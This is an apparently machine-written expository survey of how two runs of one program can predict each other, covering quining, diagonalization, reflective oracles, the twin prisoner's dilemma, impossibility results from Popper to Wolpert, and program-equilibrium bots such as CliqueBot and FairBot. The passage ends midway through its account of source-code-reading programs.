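# Agents that model copies of themselves: how two runs of one program can predict each other without contradiction

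## Two runs of one program, each predicting the other

In decision theory and computer science, an agent is a system that chooses actions based on what it knows about its surroundings. If the agent is a computer program, its surroundings can include a second run of the same program, for example in another robot with identical software or in a simulation built to find out what the agent will do. The agent's best action may then depend on what the other run does, so each run has to predict the other. The problem, which has no settled name in the literature, is to say under what conditions both predictions can be correct at once.

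Here, a *run* is one execution of a program on a given input. A *copy* of an agent is another instance of the same program, with its own run.

Agents face copies of themselves in some familiar problems. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) survey the difficulties of agents that are part of the world they reason about, and note early on that an agent smaller than its environment may find others like itself there. They ask whether a robot whose twin has the same source code and the same experiences should act as though its decisions control both machines. Philosophers had already met this question through Newcomb's problem, in which a person receives a million if a predictor foresaw that they would decline a smaller sum, a thousand. Lewis (1979) treated simulation as the model case of such prediction. The predictor builds a replica of the chooser, puts it in a replica of the predicament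 and sees whether it takes the thousand, so the predictor contains a copy of the agent.

### How a program gets its own source code

To reason about a copy of itself in detail, a program needs the copy's source code, which is also its own. It is not obvious that a program can have its own source code, because a text that quoted itself in full would have to be longer than itself.

The technique of *quining*, named after the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, avoids the difficulty. It rests on a theorem that the logician Stephen Kleene published in 1938. *Kleene's Amazing Second Recursion Theorem* (Moschovakis, 2010) recounts that Kleene stated and proved it in two lines of a short note about something else. The theorem states that for any computable task f that takes the text of a program and an ordinary input x, there is a program z that computes f(z, x) when given x, which means that z performs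 the task using its own text as the program text.

To prove this, let S(t, y) be the operation that takes a program t and returns a new program, which is t with its first input fixed as y. Let e be a program that, given t and x, computes f(S(t, t), x), and let z = S(e, e). Running z on x means running e on the inputs e and x, which gives f(S(e, e), x), and this equals f(z, x).

The program z rebuilds its own text from a template, so no text in this construction quotes itself. Fenner (2024) stresses in *Notes on Self-Reference in Computation* that no machine starts with its own description on its tape, so a machine that uses its description spends the first part of its computation producing it. Fenner also proves a double version, in which two different programs each obtain the text of both, but two copies of one program need only the single version.

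Quining gives an agent only its own source code. To predict another run, the agent must also know that the run is a copy of itself and what input the copy has received. The rest of this section assumes the agent knows both, but problems still arise.

### Why simulation never ends

The natural way to find out what a copy will output is to run its source code. Fenner gives as an exercise a program that does nothing but run itself on the input it has received, and so never stops. Two runs that simulate each other never stop either. Suppose the first run finishes after n steps. It has simulated the whole second run and done some extra work, so the second run takes fewer than n steps. But the second run has also simulated the whole first run, so the first takes fewer steps than the second. Each run would have to be shorter than the other, which is impossible, so neither finishes.

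A program can simulate itself and still stop. Fenner's program for the factorial of n runs itself on n − 1, so the input shrinks at every call until it reaches 0 and the program stops. When a run simulates a copy of itself on the same input, nothing shrinks from one simulation to the next, so it lacks this guarantee of stopping.

Adding a time limit does not make the method work either. Suppose the program simulates its copy for a thousand steps and guesses if no output has appeared by then. The copy also uses its first thousand steps for simulation, so it never produces an output in time. Both runs therefore always guess, and the simulation does not make the guess any more accurate.

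### The program that does the opposite

Perhaps a cleverer method of prediction would avoid the regress. Suppose, then, that there is a predictor which always answers, and correctly, when a program consults it about any other program. Consider a program that asks the predictor what its copy will output, 0 or 1, and then outputs the opposite. The two runs have the same input and use no randomness, so both output the same value, A. If the prediction is correct, then

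A = 1 − A,

and neither 0 nor 1 satisfies the equation. No such predictor can exist. The argument is an instance of *diagonalization*, the construction of a program that obtains a prediction of its own output and then contradicts it. Fenner uses the one-run form to show that no program can decide in general whether a given program accepts a given input.

The regress and the contradiction are different failures. If the contrary program runs its copy instead of consulting a predictor, it loops forever and outputs nothing, so there is no contradiction. The contradiction appears only if we assume that the question has an answer and that the program can obtain it.

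Two different contrary programs, with outputs A and B, would have to satisfy A = 1 − B and B = 1 − A, which they do whenever one outputs 0 and the other outputs 1. Two runs of the same program must also satisfy A = B, which rules out both of these solutions. Different programs can still lead to a contradiction, though. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) opens with Matching Pennies, a game in which one player wins if the two choices agree and the other wins if they differ. If each player predicts the other and plays to win, A = B and B = 1 − A must both hold, which is impossible. Unlimited computing power does not help, since the example already assumes it. A halting oracle, an imaginary device that reveals whether any ordinary program ever stops, does not help either, because players who consult it are no longer ordinary programs and it does not cover them.

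The contradiction disappears if the predictor reports a probability p that the copy outputs 1. Suppose the contrary program draws 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, then outputs the opposite of its draw. It outputs 1 with probability 1 − p, so the prediction is correct when p = 1 − p, which gives p = 1/2. Fallenstein and colleagues build on this idea with the *reflective oracle*, a device that answers questions about programs, including programs that may consult the device itself, and sometimes answers at random.

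A *fixed point* is a set of predictions that come true when the agents act on them. The contrary program has no fixed point if predictions must be definite answers, but it has exactly one if they can be probabilities.

### Three games for two runs

We will use three games as running examples. In each, two runs of one program output 0 or 1, and each run's payoff depends on both outputs. The *matching game* rewards the runs for giving the same output, and the *differing game* rewards them for giving different outputs. The *twin prisoner's dilemma* pits individual advantage against joint advantage in a game played against a copy, where 1 means "cooperate" and 0 means "defect".

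| Outputs | Matching game | Differing game | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 1 | 1 each | 0 each | 3 each |
| Both 0 | 1 each | 0 each | 1 each |
| One 1, one 0 | 0 each | 1 each | 0 for the run that output 1, 5 for the run that output 0 |

Exact copies score 0 in the differing game, whatever program they run, because a computer that executes the same program on the same input, with the same random bits, goes through the same steps to the same output. Leslie (1991) made this point about people. He imagined a universe whose other half contains an exact double of him. If he throws a stone, the double throws one too, and "could not fail to". Leslie did not regard this as causation, and coined the word "quasi-causing" for it.

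The two runs can produce different outputs only if something distinguishes them. Their inputs may differ, if only by a label, "first" or "second", or each run may draw its own random bits. A program that outputs 0 when its label is "first" and 1 when its label is "second" wins the differing game every time.

### What separate predictions leave open

Suppose that each run outputs 1 with probability 1/2 and correctly assigns that probability to the other run outputting 1. Each then has an accurate *marginal*, the probability of the other run's output taken by itself. But the payoffs in the games depend on the combination of outputs, and the marginals do not determine how often each combination occurs.

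A *joint model* is a single probability distribution over the pair of outputs. The first run outputs 1 half the time, so if both runs output 1 with probability t, the first outputs 1 while the second outputs 0 with probability 1/2 − t. The second run also outputs 1 half the time, so the opposite mismatch has the same probability. The probability that both output 0 is therefore 1 − t − 2(1/2 − t) = t.

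| | Second run outputs 1 | Second run outputs 0 |
|---|---|---|
| First run outputs 1 | t | 1/2 − t |
| First run outputs 0 | 1/2 − t | t |

No entry can be negative, so t can be anything from 0 to 1/2, and every value in that range is consistent with the marginals. If each run outputs an independent random bit, t = 1/4. If both output one shared random bit, they always agree and t = 1/2. If the program outputs the shared bit when its label is "first" and the opposite bit when its label is "second", the runs always differ and t = 0. The program can also use a shared biased coin to choose between these last two rules, and varying the bias gives every value of t between 0 and 1/2.

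A run's expected payoff depends on t, so an agent that knows the marginals exactly may still be unable to predict what it will earn. The expected payoff is 2t in the matching game and 1 − 2t in the differing game, so either can be anything from 0 to 1 while the marginals stay the same. In the twin prisoner's dilemma it is 3t + 1t + 5(1/2 − t), or 2.5 − t.

The range of possible values for t narrows as the outputs become more predictable. If each run outputs 1 with probability p, then t can be anywhere from max(0, 2p − 1) to p. At p = 0 or p = 1, only one value is possible. The marginals therefore determine the joint distribution for deterministic programs with known outputs, and leave it open only when the outputs are random or unknown.

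A satisfactory account of two runs that predict each other must therefore meet more than one standard. *Marginal accuracy* is the condition that each run's prediction of the other equals the other's true output probabilities. *Joint coherence* is the stricter condition that both runs' predictions, including those about whether the outputs match, come from one distribution, which the actual outputs also follow. Suppose one run assumes t = 1/2 and its copy assumes t = 1/4. Both have accurate marginals, but the first is certain that the outputs will match and the second gives a match a probability of 1/2, so at least one of them is wrong.

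The *identity constraint* concerns exact copies. If two runs have the same program, input and random bits, a joint model must give probability zero to their outputs differing. In the table, this means t must be 1/2. Joint coherence already implies this, because the outputs of exact copies never differ, but I state the constraint separately because an agent can satisfy it even when it cannot meet the other two conditions. Demski and Garrabrant discuss *logical uncertainty*, an agent's uncertainty about the consequences of what it already knows. For example, an agent may have its full source code but too little time to work out what that code will output. It might reasonably give each output probability 1/2 even though one of them is certain, and so fall short of marginal accuracy. It can still be sure that its exact copy will output the same thing, and a model with t = 1/4 would not include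 that knowledge.

### Equilibria and decision theories

Game theory and decision theory each have two standard concepts that treat the link between the runs differently.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of independent strategies, each a best response to the others. Because the strategies are independent, t is 1/4 when each of two players outputs 1 half the time. The matching game has three Nash equilibria: both players output 1, both output 0, or both toss separate fair coins. The differing game also has three: the first player outputs 1 and the second outputs 0, the reverse, or both toss separate fair coins. Two runs with no labels to tell them apart can use only the coin tosses in the differing game. The twin prisoner's dilemma has one equilibrium, in which both players defect, because defecting yields 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector.

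A *correlated equilibrium* is a joint distribution over actions in which the players' actions need not be independent. An outside source draws an action for each player from the distribution, and each player's assigned action must be the best one given what the assignment reveals about the others. In the half-and-half family, a player assigned 1 knows that the other has 1 with probability 2t. In the matching game, that player's expected payoff is 2t for obeying and 1 − 2t for disobeying, so the distribution is a correlated equilibrium when t is at least 1/4. In the differing game the inequality reverses, so t must be at most 1/4. No member of the family is a correlated equilibrium in the twin prisoner's dilemma, because a player assigned 1 always gains by switching to 0.

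*Causal decision theory* (CDT) recommends the action with the best effects, holding fixed whatever the action does not cause. One twin's choice does not affect the other's, so the probability q that the copy cooperates is held fixed. Cooperating yields an expected 3q and defecting yields 5q + (1 − q) = 1 + 4q, which is larger for every q. A CDT agent therefore defects, as does its copy, and each receives 1. *Evidential decision theory* (EDT) recommends the action with the best expected outcome, conditional on the agent taking it. An agent's choice is conclusive evidence that its exact copy chooses the same, so cooperating yields 3, defecting yields 1, and an EDT agent cooperates. Causal decision theorists accept that the evidence is good but deny that it is relevant to the decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes cooperating with a twin as "auspicious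 but not efficacious".

The two theories also require different information from a model of the copy. In these games CDT uses only the marginal q. In the differing game it outputs 0 if q is above 1/2 and 1 if q is below, so an unlabelled CDT agent with accurate predictions is another version of the contrary program. Its only fixed point is q = 1/2, where CDT assigns each output an expected payoff of 1/2. If the two runs share their random bits, however, they will get 0 every time. A defender of CDT can reply that its expectations are meant for comparing actions, not for forecasting payoffs. That is a fair defence of the choice, but the agent still needs a joint model of the two outputs to predict what will happen.

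EDT needs the joint model to choose at all. Suppose that in the twin prisoner's dilemma each run cooperates with probability 1/2, and both cooperate with probability t. Given that one run cooperates, its copy cooperates with probability 2t, so cooperation has an expected payoff of 6t. Defection has an expected payoff of 5(1 − 2t) + 2t, or 5 − 8t. Cooperation is therefore better if t exceeds 5/14, about 0.36, and defection is better if t is lower. Acting on the model can make it false. An agent that believes t = 0.4 cooperates every time, which contradicts the marginal of 1/2 it started from. Within this family, only t = 5/14 can be a fixed point, because there the agent is indifferent and may output either action. Even then, the two runs' random choices would have to be correlated so that both cooperate with probability exactly 5/14.

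If an EDT agent instead becomes certain that it will cooperate, it cannot calculate the expected value of defecting, so it has nothing to compare cooperation with. The probability of an outcome B given an action A is P(A and B) divided by P(A), which is 0/0 for an action the agent is sure it will not take. Demski and Garrabrant describe this problem for any agent that knows its own behaviour.

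## Early proofs that mutual prediction can fail, 1950 to 2008

Philosophers devised versions of the contrary program to find out whether a deterministic world must also be predictable. Economists later reached similar results when they asked whether rational players can learn to predict each other. None of these writers were considering copies, so we need to check whether an agent and its copy satisfy each proof's assumptions.

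### Machines that predict themselves and people who defy prediction

In 1950 Karl Popper argued in a two-part paper, *Indeterminism in Quantum Physics and in Classical Physics*, that a predicting machine cannot fully predict itself, even if it obeys classical physics. According to Takács's article on the paradox of predictability, Popper derived this from Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved.

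Self-prediction also has a physical limit, which can be seen without Gödel. A machine's memory is part of its state, so a forecast of the whole state must include the stored forecast itself. In general, a machine with 1,000 bits of memory has no room to store a forecast of all 1,000 bits and still do anything else. Quining does not help, because it gives a program its own text, not the machine's full state at a later time.

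A complete forecast of an exact copy is also a complete forecast of oneself, so Popper's conclusion applies to copies. But it covers only complete forecasts, and the matching game requires a forecast of one bit. A program that always outputs 1 can easily predict that its copy will do the same. Popper's argument also does not rule out prediction by a separate, larger machine.

Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, located the obstacle in what the predicted person wants. He imagined a predictor and a chooser, the avoider, and made three assumptions:

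- The avoider chooses rationally between at least two options.
- Surprising the predictor is worth more to the avoider than any difference between the options themselves.
- The avoider knows all the information behind the forecast and can work out what follows from it before choosing.

Suppose the predictor's information correctly implies that the avoider will take a certain option. The avoider can draw the same inference and take a different option, which makes the forecast false and contradicts the supposition. Scriven concluded that the information implies either a false forecast or none at all. People already knew that publishing a forecast can make it false, but keeping this forecast secret does not help, because the avoider can work it out. Scriven added that one can easily program a computer to behave this way.

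He also answered several objections. A third person who watches both parties might predict the avoider, but only if the avoider does not want to defy this person too, or does not know what this person knows. An avoider with n options can falsify at most n − 1 different forecasts at once.

Another objection was that the predictor might still correctly forecast how often the avoider makes each choice. Scriven replied that if the predictor expects the avoider to choose from some group of options r% of the time, the avoider can do so (100 − r)% of the time. This reply fails when r is 50, because the forecast is then correct. The contrary program has the same fixed point when its predictions are probabilities. To avoid every fixed point, the avoider has to change its frequency abruptly at some forecast. For instance, it could never choose from the group if the forecast is 50% or more, and always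 do so if it is less.

Herbert Simon showed that a pollster can sometimes publish a correct election forecast even though voters react to it. His result requires the vote to vary continuously with the forecast, because a continuous function from percentages to percentages must have at least one point where the output equals the input. Scriven responded with a counterexample in which some of a candidate's supporters desert as soon as the forecast shows the candidate winning. The candidate's vote then drops abruptly when the forecast passes 50%, and if enough supporters desert, no published forecast is correct.

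Scriven's main conclusion is too strong for a deterministic world, where complete information does imply what the avoider will do. But the predictor and the avoider cannot both work it out in time. A year later, Lewis and Richardson built their reply, *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, on this question of time. The predictor's failure is significant only if the predictor had enough computing time to finish its forecast, and the avoider can duplicate that forecast only if it also has enough time. How much time each needs depends on how much the other uses. Scriven assumed, without stating it, that some pair of amounts is enough for both. Lewis and Richardson called this assumption the Compatibility Premise and saw no reason to accept it.

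In the simplest case, the predictor and the avoider must each reproduce the other's whole calculation, so only the one with more time can finish. If the predictor finishes, its prediction comes true, and otherwise it can only guess.

For every avoider there is a possible predictor with enough time to succeed, and for every predictor there is a possible avoider with enough time to escape. Scriven needed a single avoider who escapes every predictor. An avoider with no time limit would qualify, but then a predictor with no time limit is equally possible. If either finished, the other could eventually finish too, and the contradiction would return. Both would therefore have to calculate forever, which Lewis and Richardson denied is possible even in principle.

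Lewis and Richardson's reply is convincing, but it applies only to avoiders. The Compatibility Premise fails because the avoider would use the completed forecast to make the forecast false. If the predicted party is not trying to surprise anyone, the argument does not rule out both calculations finishing. Two copies still cannot finish by simulating each other, but Lewis and Richardson did not show that simulation is the only method.

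Ken Binmore brought the problem into game theory in *Modelling Rational Players* (1987). He treated players as Turing machines, a standard mathematical model of computer programs, and had them exchange their Gödel numbers, the integers that encode their programs, before the game. He concluded, as quoted by Fallenstein and colleagues, that a universal Turing machine, which can run any program, can predict the opposing machine but cannot "predict its opponents' behavior perfectly and simultaneously participate in the action of the game". Binmore inferred that perfect rationality is an unattainable ideal.

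This holds for a machine that has to predict every possible opponent, because some opponents are contrary and others simulate the machine in return. But some pairs of machines can predict each other and play well, such as two that always output 1 in the matching game.

### Learning from past play

Players who cannot deduce each other's behaviour might still learn it from experience. In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (1993), Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who play the same game repeatedly, see all past actions and care about their total discounted payoff. Each player starts with a *prior*, which assigns probabilities to the strategies the others might use. The player updates this prior by Bayes' rule and plays a best response to the resulting beliefs.

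Their theorem assumes that the priors contain a *grain of truth*, meaning that each player gives positive probability, however small, to the strategies the others actually use. A somewhat weaker condition, *absolute continuity*, is enough. It requires each player's beliefs to give positive probability to every event that has positive probability under the actual strategies. Forecasts of future play then converge to the truth with probability 1, and play eventually gets arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

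A grain of truth is enough because a Bayesian forecast is a weighted average over hypotheses. If the true strategy has prior probability w, the forecast gives any sequence of actions at least w times its true probability. If the forecasts kept missing by a fixed amount, the ratio of forecast probability to true probability would eventually fall below w, which is impossible. When the opponent has two actions, a standard inequality bounds the expected sum of squared errors by half the natural logarithm of 1/w. For w = 1/1000 the bound is about 3.45, so the player can expect at most about 345 periods in which the forecast misses by 0.1 or more, however long the game lasts.

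For two runs of one program, a grain of truth means that the program's prior gives positive probability to the program's own strategy. This is hard to arrange because the strategy is a best response to the prior. Adding the strategy to the prior may change the best response, and the new strategy may again be missing from the prior.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) describes the *grain of truth problem* as finding a reasonably large class of strategies that contains the best responses to priors over the class. The class of all strategies is too large. It is uncountable, so no prior can give every member positive probability. A class that contains only the strategies of one Nash equilibrium works trivially, but players who are certain of the equilibrium from the start have nothing to learn.

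Kalai and Lehrer's example is a repeated prisoner's dilemma with *grim-trigger* strategies. The strategy g(t) cooperates up to period t and defects afterwards, and it also defects forever once either player has defected. The class contains g(t) for every t, as well as g(∞), which never defects first. Suppose a player knows only that the opponent's strategy is in this class. After any defection, the opponent will defect forever, so the player should too. Before that, the player only has to choose when, if ever, to defect first, and each choice is a strategy in the class. The best response is therefore in the class, whatever the player's prior.

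With the payoffs of the twin prisoner's dilemma, a player who is certain of facing g(∞) can earn 3 in every period, or 5 once and 1 in each later period. If a payoff one period later counts for δ times as much, permanent cooperation is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, or δ ≥ 1/2. So patient players can learn to cooperate here, but the example works only because the class is narrow. It contains no strategy that forgives, alternates or randomizes, and it fits one known game.

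### Why larger classes fail

Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, show how a prior that looks broad and reasonable can fail. In repeated Matching Pennies with slightly unequal prizes, suppose each player believes the other tosses the same biased coin every day, and gives every possible bias some weight. On almost any day, the resulting forecast makes one side of the penny strictly better, so a rational player shows that side for certain. Each player thus expects the other to randomize, but neither does. As the evidence changes, each shows heads on some days and tails on others in a pattern that no biased coin describes, so neither player's hypotheses include the other's actual strategy.

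John Nachbar proved in papers of 1997 and 2005 that the trouble is general. His theorem covers repeated games like Matching Pennies, in which no action is always at least as good as the others, and in which a player does better by seeing the opponent's action first than by moving first in full view. As Wyeth and colleagues summarize it, no class of strategies can meet all four of these conditions:

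- **Learnability:** each player learns to predict the other's actions.
- **Caution and symmetry:** simple changes to a strategy, such as swapping the names of the actions, give another strategy in the class.
- **Purity:** for every randomizing strategy in the class, there is a deterministic one that only takes actions to which the randomizing strategy gives more than some fixed probability.
- **Consistency:** each player always has a nearly best response in the class.

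Matching Pennies shows how the conditions conflict. Suppose Ann wins when the pennies match, and the class contains a nearly best response for her. By purity, the class also contains a deterministic version of that strategy, which uses only actions that the original takes with appreciable probability and so should do nearly as well. By symmetry, Bob could be using the strategy that computes which side this deterministic version will show and plays the opposite. By learnability, Ann comes to predict Bob, so a good response would win almost every round. But the deterministic version loses every round against Bob, so it is not a good response.

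Bob's strategy is again the contrary program, which Ann must now include among her hypotheses. The class of grim-trigger strategies avoids the contradiction by excluding such opponents. A class can also allow randomized strategies, which is how the later solution to the grain of truth problem avoids Nachbar's result.

### Matching Pennies with private prizes

Foster and Young's own theorem makes no assumption about priors. Their players may use any rule to learn from observed actions, but they do not know each other's payoffs. In the example, A receives an ice cream cone when both pennies show heads and a milkshake when both show tails, while B receives a coke or a bag of chips when the pennies differ. A random draw before the first round determines how much each player likes the prizes.

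Suppose first that the players care only about the current round and that the prizes are worth nearly the same. A player who is not exactly indifferent shows one side for certain. If both players do this, one of them loses. For example, if both show heads, B loses. B would have chosen heads only after forecasting a probability of about 1/2 or less that A would show heads. The true probability was 1, so B's forecast was off by about 1/2 or more. Both forecasts can therefore be accurate only if at least one player randomizes.

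But a rational player randomizes only when exactly indifferent. Let B's payoff be 0 for losing, 1 + x for winning with heads and 1 + y for winning with tails, where x and y are small private numbers. If B expects heads from A with probability q, showing heads is worth (1 − q)(1 + x) and showing tails is worth q(1 + y). These are equal only if

q = (1 + x) / (2 + x + y).

B's forecast q depends on the actions so far but not on x and y, which carry no information about A. There are finitely many histories of each length, so B can make only countably many different forecasts. If x and y come from a continuous distribution, the probability that the right-hand side equals one of these forecasts is zero. The same goes for A. So with probability 1, neither A nor B is ever indifferent, and in every round at least one forecast is badly wrong.

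James Jordan had used this argument in 1993 to show that such short-sighted players cannot learn a mixed equilibrium. Foster and Young extended it to players who plan ahead, who might otherwise settle into a predictable pattern of conditional strategies. If both players learned to predict, their forecasts would at some point be almost right for many consecutive rounds. Each player can secure an average payoff of almost zero by tossing a fair coin, and the two payoffs nearly cancel, so neither can expect to gain much. If one player then strongly favoured one side, the other would predict it and gain a lot, so both must randomize throughout these rounds. A player who randomizes throughout must be indifferent between showing heads every time and showing tails every time. Even a small increase in the payoffs for heads would break this indifference, so only one exact value allows it, and a random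 draw hits that value with probability zero.

The theorem covers any finite two-player zero-sum game in which every equilibrium uses all the actions, provided the random changes to the payoffs are small. For almost every draw of payoffs, the average squared error of at least one player's forecasts does not go to zero, so that player never learns to predict. Play also does not come close to a Nash equilibrium. Foster and Young's preprint says that at least one player makes a bad forecast in almost every period. The abstract of the published *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* claims this only for a positive fraction of periods, which fits the theorem better.

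An outside observer may still see regular behaviour. If each player in Matching Pennies responds to how often the other has chosen heads or tails, the long-run frequencies of their choices converge to the equilibrium frequencies, even though the players do not predict each other's next move. A player's forecasts can also be right on average across all the opponents the player might have met, but wrong for almost every individual opponent.

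Exact copies that recognize each other know each other's payoffs and code, so the theorem does not apply to them directly. In Matching Pennies with equal and known prizes, both players can correctly forecast that the other will play heads with probability 1/2. But the proof does expose a weakness in that solution, which is that each player has to randomize in exactly the proportion that leaves the other indifferent, yet has no reason of its own to choose that proportion.

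### A liar paradox between two believers

In *An Impossibility Theorem on Beliefs in Games* (2006), Adam Brandenburger and H. Jerome Keisler set learning aside and asked which beliefs two players can hold about each other. They distinguished what a player believes from what the player *assumes*, which is the player's strongest belief and implies all the others. They then considered a case in which Ann believes that Bob assumes that Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong.

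A contradiction arises if Ann believes that Bob assumes that she believes his assumption is wrong. If she does believe it is wrong, then what she thinks Bob assumes is true, so she must also consider his assumption right. If she does not believe it is wrong, then what she thinks Bob assumes is false, so she must believe it is wrong after all.

Formally, each player has a set of possible states. Each of Ann's states determines a nonempty set of Bob's states that she considers possible, and each of Bob's states determines a nonempty set of Ann's states that he considers possible. Bob assumes a set of Ann's states if it is exactly the set he considers possible, and his assumption is wrong if Ann's actual state is outside it. Let D be the set of Ann's states in which she is certain that Bob's assumption is wrong. Suppose that in state x Ann is certain that Bob assumes D. Then in every state of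 Bob's that she considers possible, his assumption is wrong exactly when x is not in D. But by the definition of D, x is in D exactly when she is certain that his assumption is wrong. So x is in D exactly when it is not in D, which is impossible, and therefore no such state x exists.

A model of the two players must therefore leave something out. If D contains any states, either Bob has no state in which he assumes D, or Ann has no state in which she is certain that he assumes it. Brandenburger and Keisler call a model *complete* for a language if each player can assume every statement about the other that is expressible in the language and true in some state. They proved that no model is complete for a language that contains first-order logic, the standard logic of "not", "and", "every" and "some". Some weaker languages, including one without negation, have complete models.

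The paradox limits which hypotheses two runs can consider about each other's beliefs, but it does not prevent them from predicting each other's outputs. It would arise even if neither run had anything to choose or compute.

### Wolpert's inference devices

David Wolpert's *Physical Limits of Inference* (2008) covers prediction, observation and memory with one definition. An *inference device* has a setup, which can take at least two values, and a conclusion, which is yes or no. The state of the world determines both. The device *weakly infers* a quantity if, for each value the quantity can take, some setup guarantees that the conclusion correctly answers whether the quantity has that value. The definition doesn't limit the device's speed or memory, so the theorems hold for any amount of computing power.

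No device can weakly infer everything. It cannot weakly infer the opposite of its own conclusion, because it would have to conclude "yes" exactly when it concludes "no".

Wolpert's main theorem on mutual inference is that two devices cannot both weakly infer each other's conclusions if their setups are independent, meaning that any setup of one can occur with any setup of the other. If both devices could do this, the first would have a setup for the question "Is the other's conclusion yes?", under which the two conclusions always agree. The second would have a setup for "Is the other's conclusion no?", under which they always differ. Because the setups are independent, these two could occur together, and the conclusions would then have to both agree and differ.

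Wolpert also defined *strong inference*, which is closer to emulating another device. One device strongly infers another if, for every setup of the other device and every question about that device's conclusion, it has a setup of its own that forces the other into the given setup and answers the question. No two devices can strongly infer each other, whether or not their setups are independent. Strong inference is transitive, so if two devices strongly inferred each other, each would strongly infer itself. Each would then have a setup that made its conclusion the opposite of itself, which is impossible.

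These theorems allow one device to infer another that does not infer it back. They also allow two devices to weakly infer each other if their setups are linked. Suppose that two devices always share a setup, either 0 or 1, and that each can conclude yes or no under either setup. Suppose also that their conclusions always agree under setup 0 and always differ under setup 1. Then under setup 0, each device's conclusion correctly answers whether the other's is yes, and under setup 1, it correctly answers whether the other's is no.

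Linked setups do not help exact copies, because exact copies always reach the same conclusion. The correct answer to "Is my copy's conclusion no?" would have to differ from that shared conclusion. But this problem comes from using the same bit as both the forecast and the thing being forecast. A program that stores its forecast separately from its action avoids this problem.

### Which assumption does the work

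The proofs block mutual prediction for different reasons, so there are several ways around them.

| Result | Assumption that does the work | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Popper | Exact prediction of the machine's whole state | Prediction of a single output, or by another machine |
| Scriven | Determinism: a definite response to a definite forecast | Probabilities with a fixed point, or a predictor with more time than the avoider |
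| Binmore | Determinism, and exact prediction of every opponent | Prediction of some opponents |
| Nachbar | A rich hypothesis class with deterministic versions of its members | Narrow classes, or classes without purity |
| Foster and Young | Exact optimization with private payoffs, which makes play deterministic | Known payoffs that allow exact ties |
| Brandenburger and Keisler | A complete language of beliefs | Languages without negation |
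| Wolpert | Exact answers in every possible world | One-way inference, or linked setups |

Randomness alone does not get around all of these proofs. Foster and Young allow their players to randomize and do not require exact forecasts, but prediction still fails because a strict optimizer randomizes only when its best options are exactly tied.

The negative results in learning and game theory mostly concern marginal accuracy, and Kalai and Lehrer's positive theorem goes little beyond it. As Wyeth and colleagues note, the theorem assumes independent strategies, meaning that each player randomizes separately in each period. Copies that share their random bits violate this assumption.

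## Programs that read each other's source code, from 1984 to 2025

Binmore let his players exchange their programs before the game and concluded that no machine can predict every opponent perfectly. Predicting a copy is easier, and several kinds of program can do it. Some compare the copy's text with their own, some search for a proof of what the copy will do, and some run the copy but stop at random so that the simulations don't go on forever.

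### Comparing the texts

R. Preston McAfee (1984) and J. V. Howard (1988) each described a program for the prisoner's dilemma that cooperates if the opponent's source code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls this program CliqueBot because it cooperates only within a clique of identical programs. *Program equilibrium* (Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, 2011) credits Howard with the underlying concept and Moshe Tennenholtz with its formal definition.

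In *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004), each player submits a program that can read all the submitted programs before it chooses an action. A *program equilibrium* is a Nash equilibrium of this program-submission game, so no player gains by submitting a different program while the others keep theirs. Two CliqueBots form a program equilibrium in the twin prisoner's dilemma. Each earns 3, and a player who submits any other program earns at most 1, because the remaining CliqueBot defects against it.

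Tennenholtz extended the method to every finite game. A player's *minimax* payoff is the most the player can secure when all the others try to minimize that player's payoff. Any independent strategies that give each player at least this much can be played in a program equilibrium. The shared program contains the agreed strategies and a punishment for each player. If one player's text differs from the rest, the other programs carry out that player's punishment.

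This program also reads its own index number, which works like the labels "first" and "second". Two players can therefore submit the same text and still act differently, as the differing game requires.

Tennenholtz's programs contain no loops, so they always halt. *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* (Fortnow, 2009) allows general programs and instead makes payoffs shrink the longer the programs run.

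Text comparison meets all three conditions for exact copies. Once a CliqueBot has found the texts identical, its own code determines what the copy does, so the marginal is accurate. The outputs are certain, so joint coherence and the identity constraint follow. This works because the programmer decided in advance what identical programs should do. If the program instead had to work out the copy's output after the comparison and respond to it, the regress would return.

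The method fails as soon as the texts differ. Critch (2016) calls the test for equal programs fragile. Two CliqueBots stop cooperating if one programmer adds a comment, even though the comment has no effect on what the program does. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) gives the example of a second community that writes its own slightly different CliqueBot, and the two versions defect against each other. A programmer could add a list of acceptable texts, but would then have to identify every suitable partner beforehand. The program also can't test for equal behaviour instead of equal text, because no algorithm can decide in general whether two programs always behave alike.

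### Proving what the copy will do

Suppose each program should cooperate exactly when the other does. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both satisfy this rule, so the rule alone does not determine what two copies do. Van der Hoek and colleagues proposed looking for the fixed points of such rules. Barasz and colleagues point out that there are often several fixed points or none, so the approach does not give each program a definite action.

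Barasz and colleagues studied a program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. The proofs are in Peano Arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that can also express statements about programs. FairBot obtains its own source code by quining.

Write □p for the statement "PA proves p", and let p be the statement that FairBot cooperates with its copy. If PA proves p, FairBot finds the proof and cooperates, which makes p true. So □p → p, and PA can prove this implication by examining FairBot's code. The implication does not seem to show that FairBot cooperates, since it would also hold if there were no proof and both copies defected. But a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 rules this out:

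If PA proves □p → p, then PA proves p.

Therefore PA proves that FairBot cooperates with its copy, so both runs find a proof and cooperate. Barasz and colleagues credit this result to an unpublished draft by Vladimir Slepnev. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) repeats the derivation to show that two FairBots form a Nash equilibrium.

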